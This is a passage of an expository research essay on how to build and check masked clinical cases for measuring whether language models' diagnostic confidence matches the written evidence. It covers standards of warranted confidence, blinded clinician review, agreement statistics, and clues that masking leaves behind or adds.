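| Pain, troponin | 80% | Likely |

Removing only the troponin result makes the case "uncertain" under the rule, although the probability of infarction is still 99%. The probability falls further when only the angiogram is removed, yet infarction is then "likely" under the rule. A model that follows the probabilities would be more confident in the "uncertain" case than in the "likely" one.

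The rule makes sense because a patient with a narrowed or blocked artery but no change in troponin may have unstable angina, in which the heart muscle is short of blood but survives. The rule applies to the final diagnosis. Mills and colleagues let doctors assume a heart attack when they see ST elevation and confirm it with troponin afterwards. A text can therefore justify urgent treatment without justifying the final diagnosis, and "firm enough" depends on which of these the researcher means.

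"Likely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Mills and colleagues report that among patients with acute injury but no ST elevation, imaging finds a different diagnosis in about 1 in 20. That suggests a probability near 95% for this group, well above the invented 80% for pain and troponin.

The correct label can also depend on which tests the hospital has. *The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Zaman, Makarious and colleagues, 2026) includes an exception that lets doctors presume a heart attack from typical symptoms and new ECG changes where troponin testing or imaging is unavailable. It cites a survey in Uganda in which only 43% of health facilities had troponin testing. The text with pain and ST elevation doesn't meet the standard rule, but it could meet this one if the ECG changes are new. If a masked case leaves out troponin without comment, the reader can't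 tell which rule applies.

A fair test by this standard has to tell the model which criteria the evidence must meet. When Zhou and colleagues compared commercial models on published case reports, they gave each model the reference diagnosis and the criteria for it, then asked whether the evidence was sufficient. Without the criteria, a model could reasonably call the evidence sufficient if it made a heart attack 99% probable.

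### Clinicians' estimates as the standard

A panel of clinicians can read each version of the case and estimate the probability of the diagnosis. Their estimates take into account the whole text, including its gaps and how its findings overlap, and the method works for diseases without clear criteria. But it takes several doctors' time per case, and they have to judge the masked version without knowing what the researcher removed.

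The main danger is that clinicians often estimate probabilities poorly. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States. In one scenario, they were asked about cardiac ischemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) in a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal ECG and no risk factors.

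| | Practitioners' median | Range from published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before an exercise stress test | 10% | 1–4.4% |
| After a positive test | 70% | 2–11% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive test | 21 | 2.0–2.7 |

They started too high and then treated a weak test as a strong one. Even from their own starting estimate of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 2.0 to 2.7 would have raised the probability to only about 18% to 23%. If a panel like this set the standard, a model that correctly answered 8% after the positive test would appear underconfident by 62 points.

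The practitioners also went wrong on a question that needed no medical knowledge. In the question, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every case but gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. Their median answer for the chance of disease after a positive test was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. The test's likelihood ratio is 20, the same as the invented figure for the angiogram, but the disease is so rare that it remains improbable even after such strong evidence.

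Clinicians can fail the masking test that the researcher wants to set for the model. The test is mostly about changes in probability, and Morgan and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that clinicians judge changes better than levels. In a scenario about urine infection, the practitioners' median likelihood ratio for a positive culture was 9, the same as in the literature. Yet their median estimate rose from 20% before the test to 80% after it, while the evidence supports at most 1% before and 8.3% after. Because their starting estimate was too high, the change in percentage points was also far too large. By contrast, they barely responded to a negative mammogram. Their median estimate for breast cancer was 5% both before and after it, although a negative result should cut the odds to a quarter or less.

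More than half of these practitioners were still in residency, and specialists judging diseases in their own field may do better. But the fully trained doctors in the survey also estimated a 60% chance of disease for the chest-pain patient after the positive test. Doctors outside the United States overestimate too. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors in Istanbul gave estimates higher than the evidence supported in all six scenarios. A panel's average is therefore more reliable for judging which of two texts supports more confidence than for setting the exact percentage for either. If a test's accuracy has been published, the researcher should give it to the panel.

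### Exact probability as the standard

A researcher who generates patients from known probabilities can calculate how confident a model should be in a diagnosis. In the network of Rabaey and colleagues, an expert defined how 16 variables are related, including season, smoking, symptoms and two diagnoses, pneumonia and the common cold. GPT-4o then wrote a note for each simulated patient from the symptoms and underlying conditions, but not the diagnosis. To mask the fever, a researcher would leave it out of the note, then average the probability of pneumonia over high, low and no fever, weighting each by its probability given the other findings. This gives the exact chance of pneumonia for a reader who knows the network but not whether the patient had a fever.

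The network's answer is exact only for the invented world it describes. The expert filled in the probabilities partly from personal experience and partly from figures for a local practice and for Belgium, and Rabaey and colleagues do not expect them to hold for patients in general. They also advise against using the dataset to evaluate models' clinical performance. A language model that has learned realistic disease rates could be marked down for disagreeing with the network, even if its answer would be better for a real patient. The written notes also include context that GPT-4o added and the network doesn't contain, which a reader may reasonably treat as evidence.

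*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids disputes about background knowledge by putting everything the model needs into the prompt. Each problem lists examples with several yes-or-no features and a known outcome, then gives a new example whose outcome the model must predict. The correct probability follows from the description, so a wrong answer points to faulty reasoning rather than different medical knowledge. But a model that does well on these problems could still misjudge a hospital note, where it must first work out which sentences are evidence.

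Reference probabilities can also come from counts of real patients. For structural heart disease and diabetes, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses groups of at least 100 patients who share the same recorded features, and takes the fraction with the disease as the reference probability. To mask an ECG abnormality, a researcher could recount over all patients who match on the other features. However, a fraction based on 100 patients has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and the number of groups grows quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no findings define 1,024 groups, which would take more than 100,000 patients to fill. The method therefore suits short descriptions with a few features and can't give a probability for a whole case report.

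All these calculations depend on the population. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) notes that disease rates in its automatically built network and in the reference network are not directly comparable. The automatically built network estimates rates in the general population, including healthy people, while the reference network covers only patients who have a disease. Rates that are correct for one population can give the wrong confidence for a patient from the other. As the chest-pain figures showed, this matters most in heavily masked cases.

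### The model's own success rate as the standard

Li and colleagues measure how often the model gets each version right, and use that as the target for its confidence. They sample ten answers per version and grade them against the reference diagnosis. If seven are correct, confidence should be about 70%. This method needs a reference diagnosis, repeated runs and a reliable grader, but no criteria or panel. Li and colleagues argue that the target suits a model deciding whether to answer or seek more information, because that decision depends on how likely the answer is to be correct.

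The standard can show that evidence is redundant without anyone having to judge whether it is. For the baby with Hirschsprung disease, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly ten times out of ten with the complete record and did so again when the researchers left out the physical examination, so there was no reason for its confidence to fall.

An estimate from ten answers to a single version of a case has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. This sampling noise matters less over a whole test set. Li and colleagues calculate that it adds 0.003 to 0.008 to the average squared error, while the confidence of even their specially trained models has an error of about 0.1.

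Success rates depend on the model as well as the text. On the same set of exam-style cases, the average success rate across all versions was 0.44 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.71 for Kimi K2.6, a larger model. The smaller model should therefore be less confident in its diagnoses from the same texts. Confidence set this way is useful for deciding when to trust a particular model, but it doesn't show how much the written evidence supports the diagnosis.

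The standard can also assign high confidence to a lucky guess. Suppose a model answers "heart attack" whenever it reads about chest pain in a 62-year-old. It is right ten times out of ten on the pain-only version of the example patient, so the standard sets its warranted confidence at 100%. But under the invented figures, only a third of patients with that text are having a heart attack. The model succeeds because it guesses a common disease that this patient happens to have. A model can also score well by always ruling out a rare disease. Only 11% of Gao and colleagues' patients had heart failure, so a model that always answered "no heart failure" would be right 89% of the time without reading anything.

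Li and colleagues' set of real emergency admissions limits this problem by including 50 patients with each of four abdominal diseases, so always giving the same answer is right in only a quarter of cases. But the model also has only those four diseases to choose from, which makes the task much easier than an open diagnosis. That may be why, in about three quarters of the pairs of versions from the same patient, Kimi K2.6's success rates differed by at most 0.1. Judged by success rate, most of the removals warranted almost no change in confidence. A doctor who had to consider every cause of abdominal pain might have had reason to lose far more confidence.

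By contrast, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, count even a correct diagnosis as a timing error if the model gives it too early. They reveal a case one finding at a time and mark the first point at which only the true diagnosis, out of ten candidates, still fits. Any answer before that point is too early, such as "heart attack" based on chest pain alone.

This rule identifies the guess, but it is very strict. The chest-pain patient without an angiogram would probably fail it, because Takotsubo cardiomyopathy also fits the remaining findings, even though infarction has a probability of 97.6% on the invented figures. Feng and colleagues also kept a case only if three language models marked exactly the same point. This makes the labels more consistent, but it may exclude the ambiguous cases where the evidence is hardest to judge.

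A researcher can still use the success rate to detect guessing by computing it over many patients whose texts show the same findings. If 100 patients have the pain-only text and 33 of them are having a heart attack, a model that always answers "heart attack" is right 33% of the time, which matches the probability from Bayes' rule. The test set must include patients with reflux, lung clots and the other causes of chest pain, because the guess would be right every time in a set built only from the records of heart attack patients.

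## Having clinicians check the masked cases

Every standard of warranted confidence assumes that the masking worked. A clinician who checks a masked case has to establish four things:

- The reference diagnosis is still the most likely one. The chest-pain case fails if only the pain is left and acid reflux has become more likely than a heart attack.
- The evidence is weaker than in the full case. Removing only the troponin result from the full chest-pain case hardly weakens it.
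- The text still describes a possible patient. A note can't state that the patient has not had an ECG and then compare today's ECG with last year's.
- A reader can't work out the removed finding from the rest. If the ECG result is gone but the note still says "the ambulance crew saw the ECG and drove straight to the catheter laboratory", most doctors will guess ST elevation.

### Expert review in ConfiDx and CLExEval

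The experts in ConfiDx addressed the first of these points by checking that masking had not altered the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues do not report in the article how many experts took part, whether they saw the full notes, or how many masked notes they rejected. The experts probably knew the original diagnosis, because it is hard to judge otherwise whether an edit has changed it.

The main article also refers readers to the supplement for the size of the sample that humans annotated and how well they agreed with the language-model agents. High agreement would be reassuring, because a finding that the agents miss can stay in the masked note. But it would only show that the agents and the humans mark the same evidence, and a note can still be badly masked even when all its evidence is marked correctly.

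A different experiment in the same article comes closer to an independent check. Two experts, one in hepatology and one in emergency medicine, diagnosed the cases in 200 notes from the test set of six less common diseases. They had internet access and agreed on one answer per note. Their answer matched the reference diagnosis for 162 notes (81%).

About half the notes in that test set are masked, but Zhou and colleagues do not report the experts' results separately for masked and complete notes. If exactly 100 of the 200 notes were masked, the experts could have been right on anywhere from 62 to all 100 of them. The high end would mean that the diagnosis was still recognisable in every masked note, while the low end would mean that the experts missed it in 38 masked notes and no complete ones, which would be a serious problem for the dataset. Zhou and colleagues could settle this by publishing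 both figures.

In CLExEval, the clinicians who ranked the clues also did the masking, so a medically trained person considered every edit. Ajmal M. and colleagues do not report that anyone else then read the masked cases without knowing the answer.

The reported intraclass correlation of 0.802 shows that the clinicians graded answers consistently, but it doesn't show that the masking was sound. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from real differences between the things scored and how much from disagreement between the scorers. The clinicians were scoring two models' answers on seven criteria, such as the precision of the diagnosis and the clarity of the writing. They could have graded those answers consistently even if half the masked cases no longer pointed to the reference diagnosis.

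GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, gave the right diagnosis for 95.0% of the original narratives and 32.5% of the most heavily masked cases. Whether the second figure is a poor result depends on how well doctors would do with the same masked texts. If they would also be right about a third of the time, the model did as well as anyone could expect, but if they would be right 80% of the time, it did badly.

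### Why the reader shouldn't know the answer

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows that the chest-pain patient had a heart attack may find the diagnosis obvious from "a 62-year-old with two hours of central chest pain", while someone who reads only that sentence may think of reflux, a lung clot and several other conditions. A reviewer who has also read the full case may remember the ECG and use it without noticing.

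Both effects make the reviewer too lenient. The reviewer passes cases in which another disease has become the most likely diagnosis, and labels texts "sufficient" when they contain too little evidence.

A stronger check uses clinicians who have not seen the full case. None of the published masked-case studies described here uses all of the following steps, but each step is simple.

1. An editor who has both versions and the list of removed findings confirms that every mention is gone and that nothing else has changed. This is the one job that requires knowing the answer.
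2. The researcher splits the clinicians into two groups. With 40 matched pairs, one group reads patients 1–20 in full and patients 21–40 masked, and the other group reads the opposite versions. Nobody reads the same patient twice, and if one group is more confident by temperament, that affects both versions equally.
3. For each text, the clinicians write a ranked list of diagnoses with a probability for each, including one for "something else". They also give a sufficiency judgement.
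4. They mark anything that seems impossible or oddly absent, guess what the missing result was, and underline the words that led them to the guess.
5. Only then do they give a probability for each disease on a fixed list that includes the reference diagnosis. This provides a figure for the same disease from every reader, without suggesting the answer before step 3.
6. Someone who doesn't know which version a clinician read decides whether each written diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis.

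The underlining in step 4 shows whether a doctor guessed the masked finding from a leak in the text or by sound clinical reasoning. A doctor who sees chest pain and a changing troponin may guess that the ECG was abnormal because a heart attack is likely. The masking is at fault only if the guess rests on a leak, such as the line about the ambulance crew.

Step 6 needs a list of acceptable answers agreed in advance. In *Do malpractice claim clinical case vignettes enhance diagnostic accuracy and acceptance*, a study of doctors training in general practice, the researchers had to leave one case out of their agreement figures. The patient had cauda equina syndrome, in which something presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. Most trainees answered "herniated disc", a common cause of the syndrome, and the reviewers realised only after scoring that this should also count as correct.

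Clinicians also need a shared definition of sufficient evidence, or each will use their own. *Sensitivity for multimorbidity* treats a confidence of 0.95 or more as enough for a final diagnosis. The threshold comes from an earlier study in which people gave the word "certain" an average probability of 0.96 and "very probable" 0.84. On the invented figures for the chest-pain patient, the text with pain, ECG and troponin (97.6%) would meet the threshold, but the text with only pain and troponin (80%) would not.

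Suppose that five clinicians read the full chest-pain case and five others read the version with only pain and troponin. They might answer as follows (invented results):

| | Full case | Masked case |
|---|---|---|
| Put a heart attack first | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Median probability of a heart attack | 98% | 75% |
| Judged the text sufficient | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

This pair looks sound because the readers still put a heart attack first but are less sure of it. But five readers is a small sample. If only half of all clinicians would put a heart attack first, at least four out of five readers would still do so 19% of the time by chance. With ten readers, at least eight would do so about 5% of the time. A researcher who can't recruit ten readers per text can still trust the average over many pairs more than the result for any single pair.

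The readers should also work in the setting the text describes. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* used deliberately ambiguous cases without laboratory results, so that residents' beliefs about how common each disease is could influence their answers. Heavy masking creates the same situation by accident, so a family doctor and an emergency doctor may rank the diagnoses differently even if the masking is sound.

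### Measuring agreement

When two clinicians read the same version, a researcher can check whether their judgements agree. The raw percentage is misleading because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each of them gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

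Take 100 masked cases and two clinicians, A and B, who each judge whether the text is sufficient:

| | B: sufficient | B: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| A: sufficient | 20 | 10 |
| A: insufficient | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 cases, so pₒ = 0.80. Each answers "sufficient" 30% of the time and "insufficient" 70% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the cases. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which is moderate agreement.

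Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same, and in a good set of masked cases clinicians should nearly always say that the reference diagnosis is still the most likely. Suppose two clinicians review 100 cases. Both accept the reference diagnosis in 92, and each objects to four cases that the other accepts. They agree 92% of the time, but chance agreement is 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.923, so kappa is about −0.04. A reader who saw only the kappa would think that the review had failed, so researchers should publish the full table of the clinicians' answers.

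Scorers can disagree even about whether a written diagnosis is correct. In the study of general practice trainees, the scorers' kappa was 0.64 for the most probable diagnosis and 0.55 for the list of alternatives. A high kappa doesn't show that the judgements are right, because two clinicians who both know the answer may agree perfectly and share the same hindsight bias.

### How many cases to check

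ConfiDx has 12,183 masked notes in its main dataset, 204 in the test set of less common diseases and 454 in a third set from a Minnesota hospital, or 12,841 in total. At five minutes each, one reviewer would need about 1,070 hours to check them all, or roughly 27 working weeks. Five minutes is optimistic, because just reading an average note in the main dataset takes almost seven minutes at 240 words a minute.

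Checking a random sample takes much less work but can miss errors. If a fraction p of the masked notes is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n randomly chosen notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A reviewer who finds no errors in 100 notes can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. In a dataset the size of ConfiDx, a 3% error rate would mean about 385 faulty notes.

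| Notes checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Faulty notes possible out of 12,841 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 385 |
| 300 | 1% | 128 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. If hindsight bias causes the reviewer to miss half of them and the reviewer finds no faults in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. A smaller blinded sample can therefore be more informative than a larger one whose reviewers know the answers.

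An overall error rate can also hide a problem with one disease. The main ConfiDx dataset covers 12 diseases, so a sample of 100 notes averages about eight per disease. Finding no errors in eight notes is compatible with an error rate of up to 31% for that disease. Errors may well cluster by disease, because the same criteria and masking procedure apply to every patient with that disease. It makes sense to sample each disease separately and check more notes where the criteria are complicated.

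A blinded check of every text is practical for a small dataset. CLExEval has 200 texts, so if three clinicians each spend ten minutes on every text, the check takes 100 hours, a tenth of the time already spent on the dataset and its scoring.

### Clinicians' own confidence

Clinicians in the blinded protocol report how confident they are, but there is evidence that clinicians' confidence follows their accuracy only loosely. Meyer and colleagues (2013) asked 118 general internists in the United States to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. According to a summary of the study on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site (*Physicians' diagnostic accuracy,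 confidence, and resource requests*, 2014), physicians generally overestimated their ability on both the easier and the harder cases.

*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* found a similar pattern across seven cases. The table compares the extremes of the two studies.

| Participants | Cases | Correct diagnoses | Mean confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
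| General internists | Two easier cases | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| General internists | Two harder cases | 5.8% | 6.4 |
| Dentists and dental students | Case with the most correct answers | 69.8% | 7.2 |
| Dentists and dental students | Case with the fewest correct answers | 34.9% | 6.3 |

The internists' accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points between the easier and the harder cases, but their confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. These figures compare different patients, so they don't directly show how confidence changes when evidence is removed from the same patient's text. But they suggest that if clinicians are about as confident on masked cases as on full ones, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the masking removed too little, when the clinicians had failed to notice how much was missing.

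The check should measure how often clinicians are right as well as how sure they are. If 95% of them name the reference diagnosis from the full cases and 60% do from the masked ones, masking has weakened the evidence, regardless of how confident they say they are. This comparison needs only their diagnoses, which are less affected than confidence ratings by differences in how people use a rating scale.

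Clinicians' judgements of whether a masked case contains sufficient evidence may have the same weakness. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Differences in average confidence between residents explained only 3% of the variation in their average accuracy, although an individual resident might still have been more confident in the cases they got right. Meyer and colleagues found that more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests, so an overconfident doctor would presumably also be quick to judge the evidence in a masked case sufficient.

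### When experts disagree

Experts will disagree about some masked cases even if the masking is good, and a majority vote discards that disagreement. The script concordance test, used in medical education, preserves it. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain how to build one in *Script Concordance Tests*. Each question gives a short, uncertain scenario, a possible diagnosis and a new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding affects the diagnosis on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions individually, and their answers become the scoring key.

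An answer's credit is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. In one example from Fournier and colleagues, 15 members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An examinee gets 1 point for −2, 0.13 (2/15) for −1, 0.07 (1/15) for 0, and nothing for +1 or +2. Fournier and colleagues recommend about 15 members for important examinations. Panels of fewer than 10 are less reliable, and going beyond 20 adds little.

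In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues (2025) used this method to test language models. They collected 750 questions from ten datasets and compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The best model, GPT-4o, earned 63.6% of the available credit. It matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

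The same panel can help choose what to mask, because a script concordance question shows how much adding a finding changes a diagnosis, and masking removes one. A researcher could show doctors the chest-pain case without its troponin result and ask how a rise and fall in troponin would affect the diagnosis. If most of them answer 0, removing that result from the full case won't test the model's confidence much.

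The scoring rule also works for sufficiency judgements. Suppose 15 clinicians read a masked case, and nine call the evidence insufficient while six call it sufficient. Majority vote would mark a model that answers "sufficient" as wrong, but partial credit gives it 6/9, or 0.67, which better reflects how closely the clinicians were split.

Fournier and colleagues found that questions on which the panel moderately disagrees distinguish experienced from inexperienced examinees better than questions on which everyone agrees, while very wide disagreement is mostly noise. Keeping only the masked cases with a unanimous panel would therefore discard some of the most informative ones. But partial credit rewards agreement with the panel, and the best way to score it is still disputed. If the panel is as overconfident as Meyer's internists, a model can earn full credit by being overconfident in the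 same way.

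## Clues that masking leaves behind or adds

Clinicians can catch a clue that a doctor would notice, but a language model may also respond to traces of the editing. A leftover clue can spoil a masked case by making it easier than it looks, so a model may be right to stay confident. An added cue, such as a placeholder, can spoil the case by revealing that something was removed. The model may then lower its confidence without weighing the missing evidence.

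### Leftover clues

Suppose a researcher deletes the troponin result from the chest-pain case without the angiogram, but overlooks the last sentence:

> A 62-year-old comes to the emergency department with two hours of central chest pain. The ECG shows ST elevation. Cardiologists take the patient for urgent stenting.

With the invented figures used earlier, pain and ST elevation give odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. If the stenting sentence has a likelihood ratio of 30, because a stent implies a blocked artery, the odds rise to 150 to 1 and the probability to 99.3%. A researcher who missed the sentence would expect 83% and wrongly mark a model that answered 99% as overconfident by 16 points.

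Treatments mentioned in a case can reveal the diagnosis. An audit of rare-disease cases by Yang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026), showed that language models inferred diagnoses this way.

Family history can also reveal the diagnosis. In cases of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system weakens the muscles, Liao and colleagues deleted the phrase about relatives with the same disease. One model, BioMistral, then changed its top diagnosis in an example case. Another, Qwen, kept the diagnosis, but by a much smaller margin. The phrase puts the name of the reference diagnosis back into the text, but a relative's illness is also real evidence, so a researcher can't treat the phrase as purely a leak.

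### Text written after the diagnosis

Some leftover clues are much harder to find because they are spread through the whole text. A doctor who writes a discharge summary already knows the diagnosis, and may choose and word the symptoms to fit it. In an audit called HindAudit, Zhu and colleagues measured how much such text helps a model. They used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, the database behind the main ConfiDx dataset, and sorted the diagnoses into 50 common groups.

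In the main comparison, four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters received three different texts about each of 1,053 patients and had to pick the right group out of 50.

- The arrival record reconstructs what staff knew when the patient came in: sex, main complaint, vital signs, pain score, urgency, allergies, earlier illnesses and family history.
- The benchmark-style summary is a language model's account of the patient before admission, written from the hospital record. The researchers discarded summaries that stated the diagnosis.
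- The discharge history is the part of the discharge summary that comes before the physical examination.

| Text | Average accuracy | With diagnosis names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival record | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered accuracy by about 4 points for every text, so the gaps between the texts stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues replicated the result in a second group of 1,091 patients, after fixing the test and the pass mark in advance. In that group, the summary raised accuracy by 11.1 points and the discharge history raised it by 18.1. The smoother prose of the summaries explains little of this gain, because rewriting the arrival record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

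To find out which words carried the extra information, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from the words in a summary. It was right for 49.1% of the summaries. They then deleted all words for diagnoses, tests, treatments, the hospital stay and past history, and retrained it. It was right for 49.9%, compared with 35.8% when it had only the main complaint.

The words with the most weight were mostly symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations. "Melena", black stools containing digested blood, pointed to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" pointed to a blocked bowel. In an invented example from the paper, the arrival record of a 68-year-old woman lists weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The summary of the same admission doesn't name the bleeding, but any doctor would suspect it because the summary mentions black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen.

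The woman might have told a doctor about her stools as soon as she arrived. MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so nobody can check which details they had and which an author later picked out because the diagnosis was clear. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on hindsight, because some of it, perhaps most, may be ordinary history that the arrival record lacks.

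However the black stools got into the text of a masked case, they are diagnostic evidence, and a model that reads them should be more confident. But the researcher's list of supporting findings may not include them. A masked ConfiDx note may still contain many symptom descriptions that match no criterion but point to the disease. HindAudit measured accuracy, not confidence, and used fairly small models, so it can't show how often this happens in ConfiDx. It still gives a reason not to assume that a model is ignoring the missing evidence when it stays confident about a masked hospital note.

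The problem also varies by disease. The summaries helped most with diagnoses that doctors usually confirm by imaging or a procedure, such as a blocked bowel (48 points) and an abdominal hernia (45 points). They didn't help with headache or unexplained chest pain, where the complaint is itself the diagnosis. Each group had only 10 to 31 patients, so these figures are rough.

Some diagnostic tests let the model order examinations, and a second program, the simulator, invents any result that the record lacks. The simulator often sees the final diagnosis and could leak it through these results. When Zhu and colleagues gave the diagnosis to five simulators, the invented laboratory results pointed to it at most 1.4 percentage points more often. Researchers who want to remove clues should therefore put more effort into the case text than into hiding the diagnosis from the simulator.

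### Cues that the editing adds

Zhu and colleagues found that their own masking had added a cue. When they replaced diagnosis names with a placeholder, their simple classifier did better than on the unedited text.

| Text | Unedited | Names deleted | Names replaced by a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style summary | 49.1% | 49.5% | 52.5% |
| Discharge history | 55.9% | 55.8% | 57.4% |

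This is probably because the number and position of the placeholders show how often and where the author had named the diagnosis, which differs between diseases. Using placeholders instead of deletion made little difference to the language models' results. For the smallest model, the summary's advantage over the arrival record was 14.4 points with placeholders and 14.8 with deletion. But this comparison measures which diagnosis a model picks, and a placeholder could lower the model's confidence in a diagnosis without changing it.

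Better evidence on that point comes from a task other than diagnosis. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, asked Mistral Small 3.2 whether the diagnosis in each of 1,000 artificial patient notes came before, after or at about the same time as the start of treatment. The model could decline to answer if the note didn't contain clear evidence.

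Andrew's program searched each note for one of nine time phrases, such as "prior to". It found one in 421 notes and replaced it with a placeholder. It found none in the other 579, so it left their original text intact and added a final sentence saying that the necessary time cue was missing.

| Edit | Answered before | Answered after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice added, evidence intact (579 notes) | 58.9% | 0% | 54.0% | No answers |
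| Time phrase replaced by a placeholder (421 notes) | 85.3% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 48.3% |

With the notice, the model didn't answer at all, although the evidence was still there. The placeholder marked evidence that had actually been removed, but the share of notes the model declined to answer rose only from 14.7% to 21.4%. Its accuracy on the notes it still answered fell by almost 30 points. The two edits applied to different notes, and some of the 421 may have kept other wording about time, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

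Over all 1,000 notes, the share answered fell from 70.0% to 33.1%, a drop of 369 answers. About 341 of those lost answers were for notes that had nothing removed, so pooling the two groups would make the problem look like sensible caution.

Andrew then removed the cues without leaving a sign, by telling a language model to delete the time relation from each note and not mention the omission. As a control, the same model lightly reworded notes but kept the relation. In 238 of the notes with the relation deleted, neither a search for time words nor the model itself, acting as a judge, could recover the order of events. Mistral's answer rate on these notes fell from 75.6% to 27.7%. The rate barely changed after the control edit, from 72.3% to 72.1%, so Mistral can detect missing evidence even when the note doesn't indicate that anything was removed.

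The model did much worse on another 269 notes, where the time words had been removed but the phrasing still hinted at an order. It answered about as often (68.8% of the time, compared with 65.1% before), but its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 38.4%. Always choosing the most common answer in the full set of notes would have given 35.4% accuracy. Partial evidence seems to have misled the model more than a complete lack of evidence did.

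The result for the 238 notes is probably too favourable, because the same model edited the notes, judged them and took the test. A note was included only if the model, as judge, could not work out the order from it, so the model was likely to decline to answer when tested. A smaller model, which Andrew had trained on notes with announced omissions, answered all 81 silently edited notes in its test set, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%.

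*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), a paper on automatic fact-checking, describes the same pattern. It separates easy cases, in which a placeholder or an unrelated passage replaces the evidence, from hard ones, in which the passage is on topic but incomplete. A model can solve the easy cases by recognising the format, but in the hard ones it may mistake an overlap in topic for support. The chest-pain case with the vaguer wording "Angiography shows coronary artery disease" is one of the hard ones.

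### Source cases the model already knows

Developers often train models on journal articles, so a model's training data may also include the source patient's published case report. If the model has memorized the report, it can still use a troponin result deleted from the prompt, so it stays confident and correct. Even the standard based on the model's own success rate would then treat its confidence as warranted, although the text alone doesn't justify it.

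One check compares accuracy by year of publication. A model can't have trained on a report that appeared after its training data ended, so a drop on the newest reports would suggest that it had memorized the older ones. *DiagnosisArena* (2025), a test built from journal case reports, found little sign of such a drop. The possible exception was Baichuan-M1, whose accuracy fell slightly on cases from 2024.

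That is only mildly reassuring for masked cases, because memory adds little when the model can work out the answer from findings in the text. Repeating the check on heavily masked versions would be more sensitive. If a model names a rare disease from a text that leaves clinicians unsure of the diagnosis, and does so only for older reports, it has probably remembered those reports.

Hospital notes carry a smaller risk. MIMIC-IV is available only under a data-use agreement, so its notes shouldn't be on the open web, but researchers do train medical models on them. Zhu and colleagues tested one such model, DiagGym, which simulates examination results. Its simulated laboratory results kept 72% of the diagnostic information in the real ones for patients who may have been in the training data, and 70% for 225 patients whom DiagGym's developers had held out. A model that had memorised the records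 should have shown a larger difference. Zhu and colleagues call this a coarse check, because the two groups contain different patients.

A program that looks things up can find the source case without having memorised it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, studied programs that compare a patient's symptoms with the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public catalogue that lists each disease's symptoms and cites its sources. They tested the programs on 991 patients from 154 publications. For each patient, a program scored 1 if it ranked the right disease first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

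| Catalogue | Average score |
|---|---|
| Last release before it cited the patient's case report | 0.26 |
| First release that cited the report | 0.84 |
| The same release without the entries that cite the report | 0.05 |

The patients' symptoms were the same every time. General growth of the catalogue doesn't explain the jump, since scores for patients whose reports had not recently been added to it rose by only 0.002 over a comparable period. The score of 0.05 somewhat exaggerates the dependence, because Ahmed and colleagues removed every entry that cited the report, even if other publications supported the same fact.

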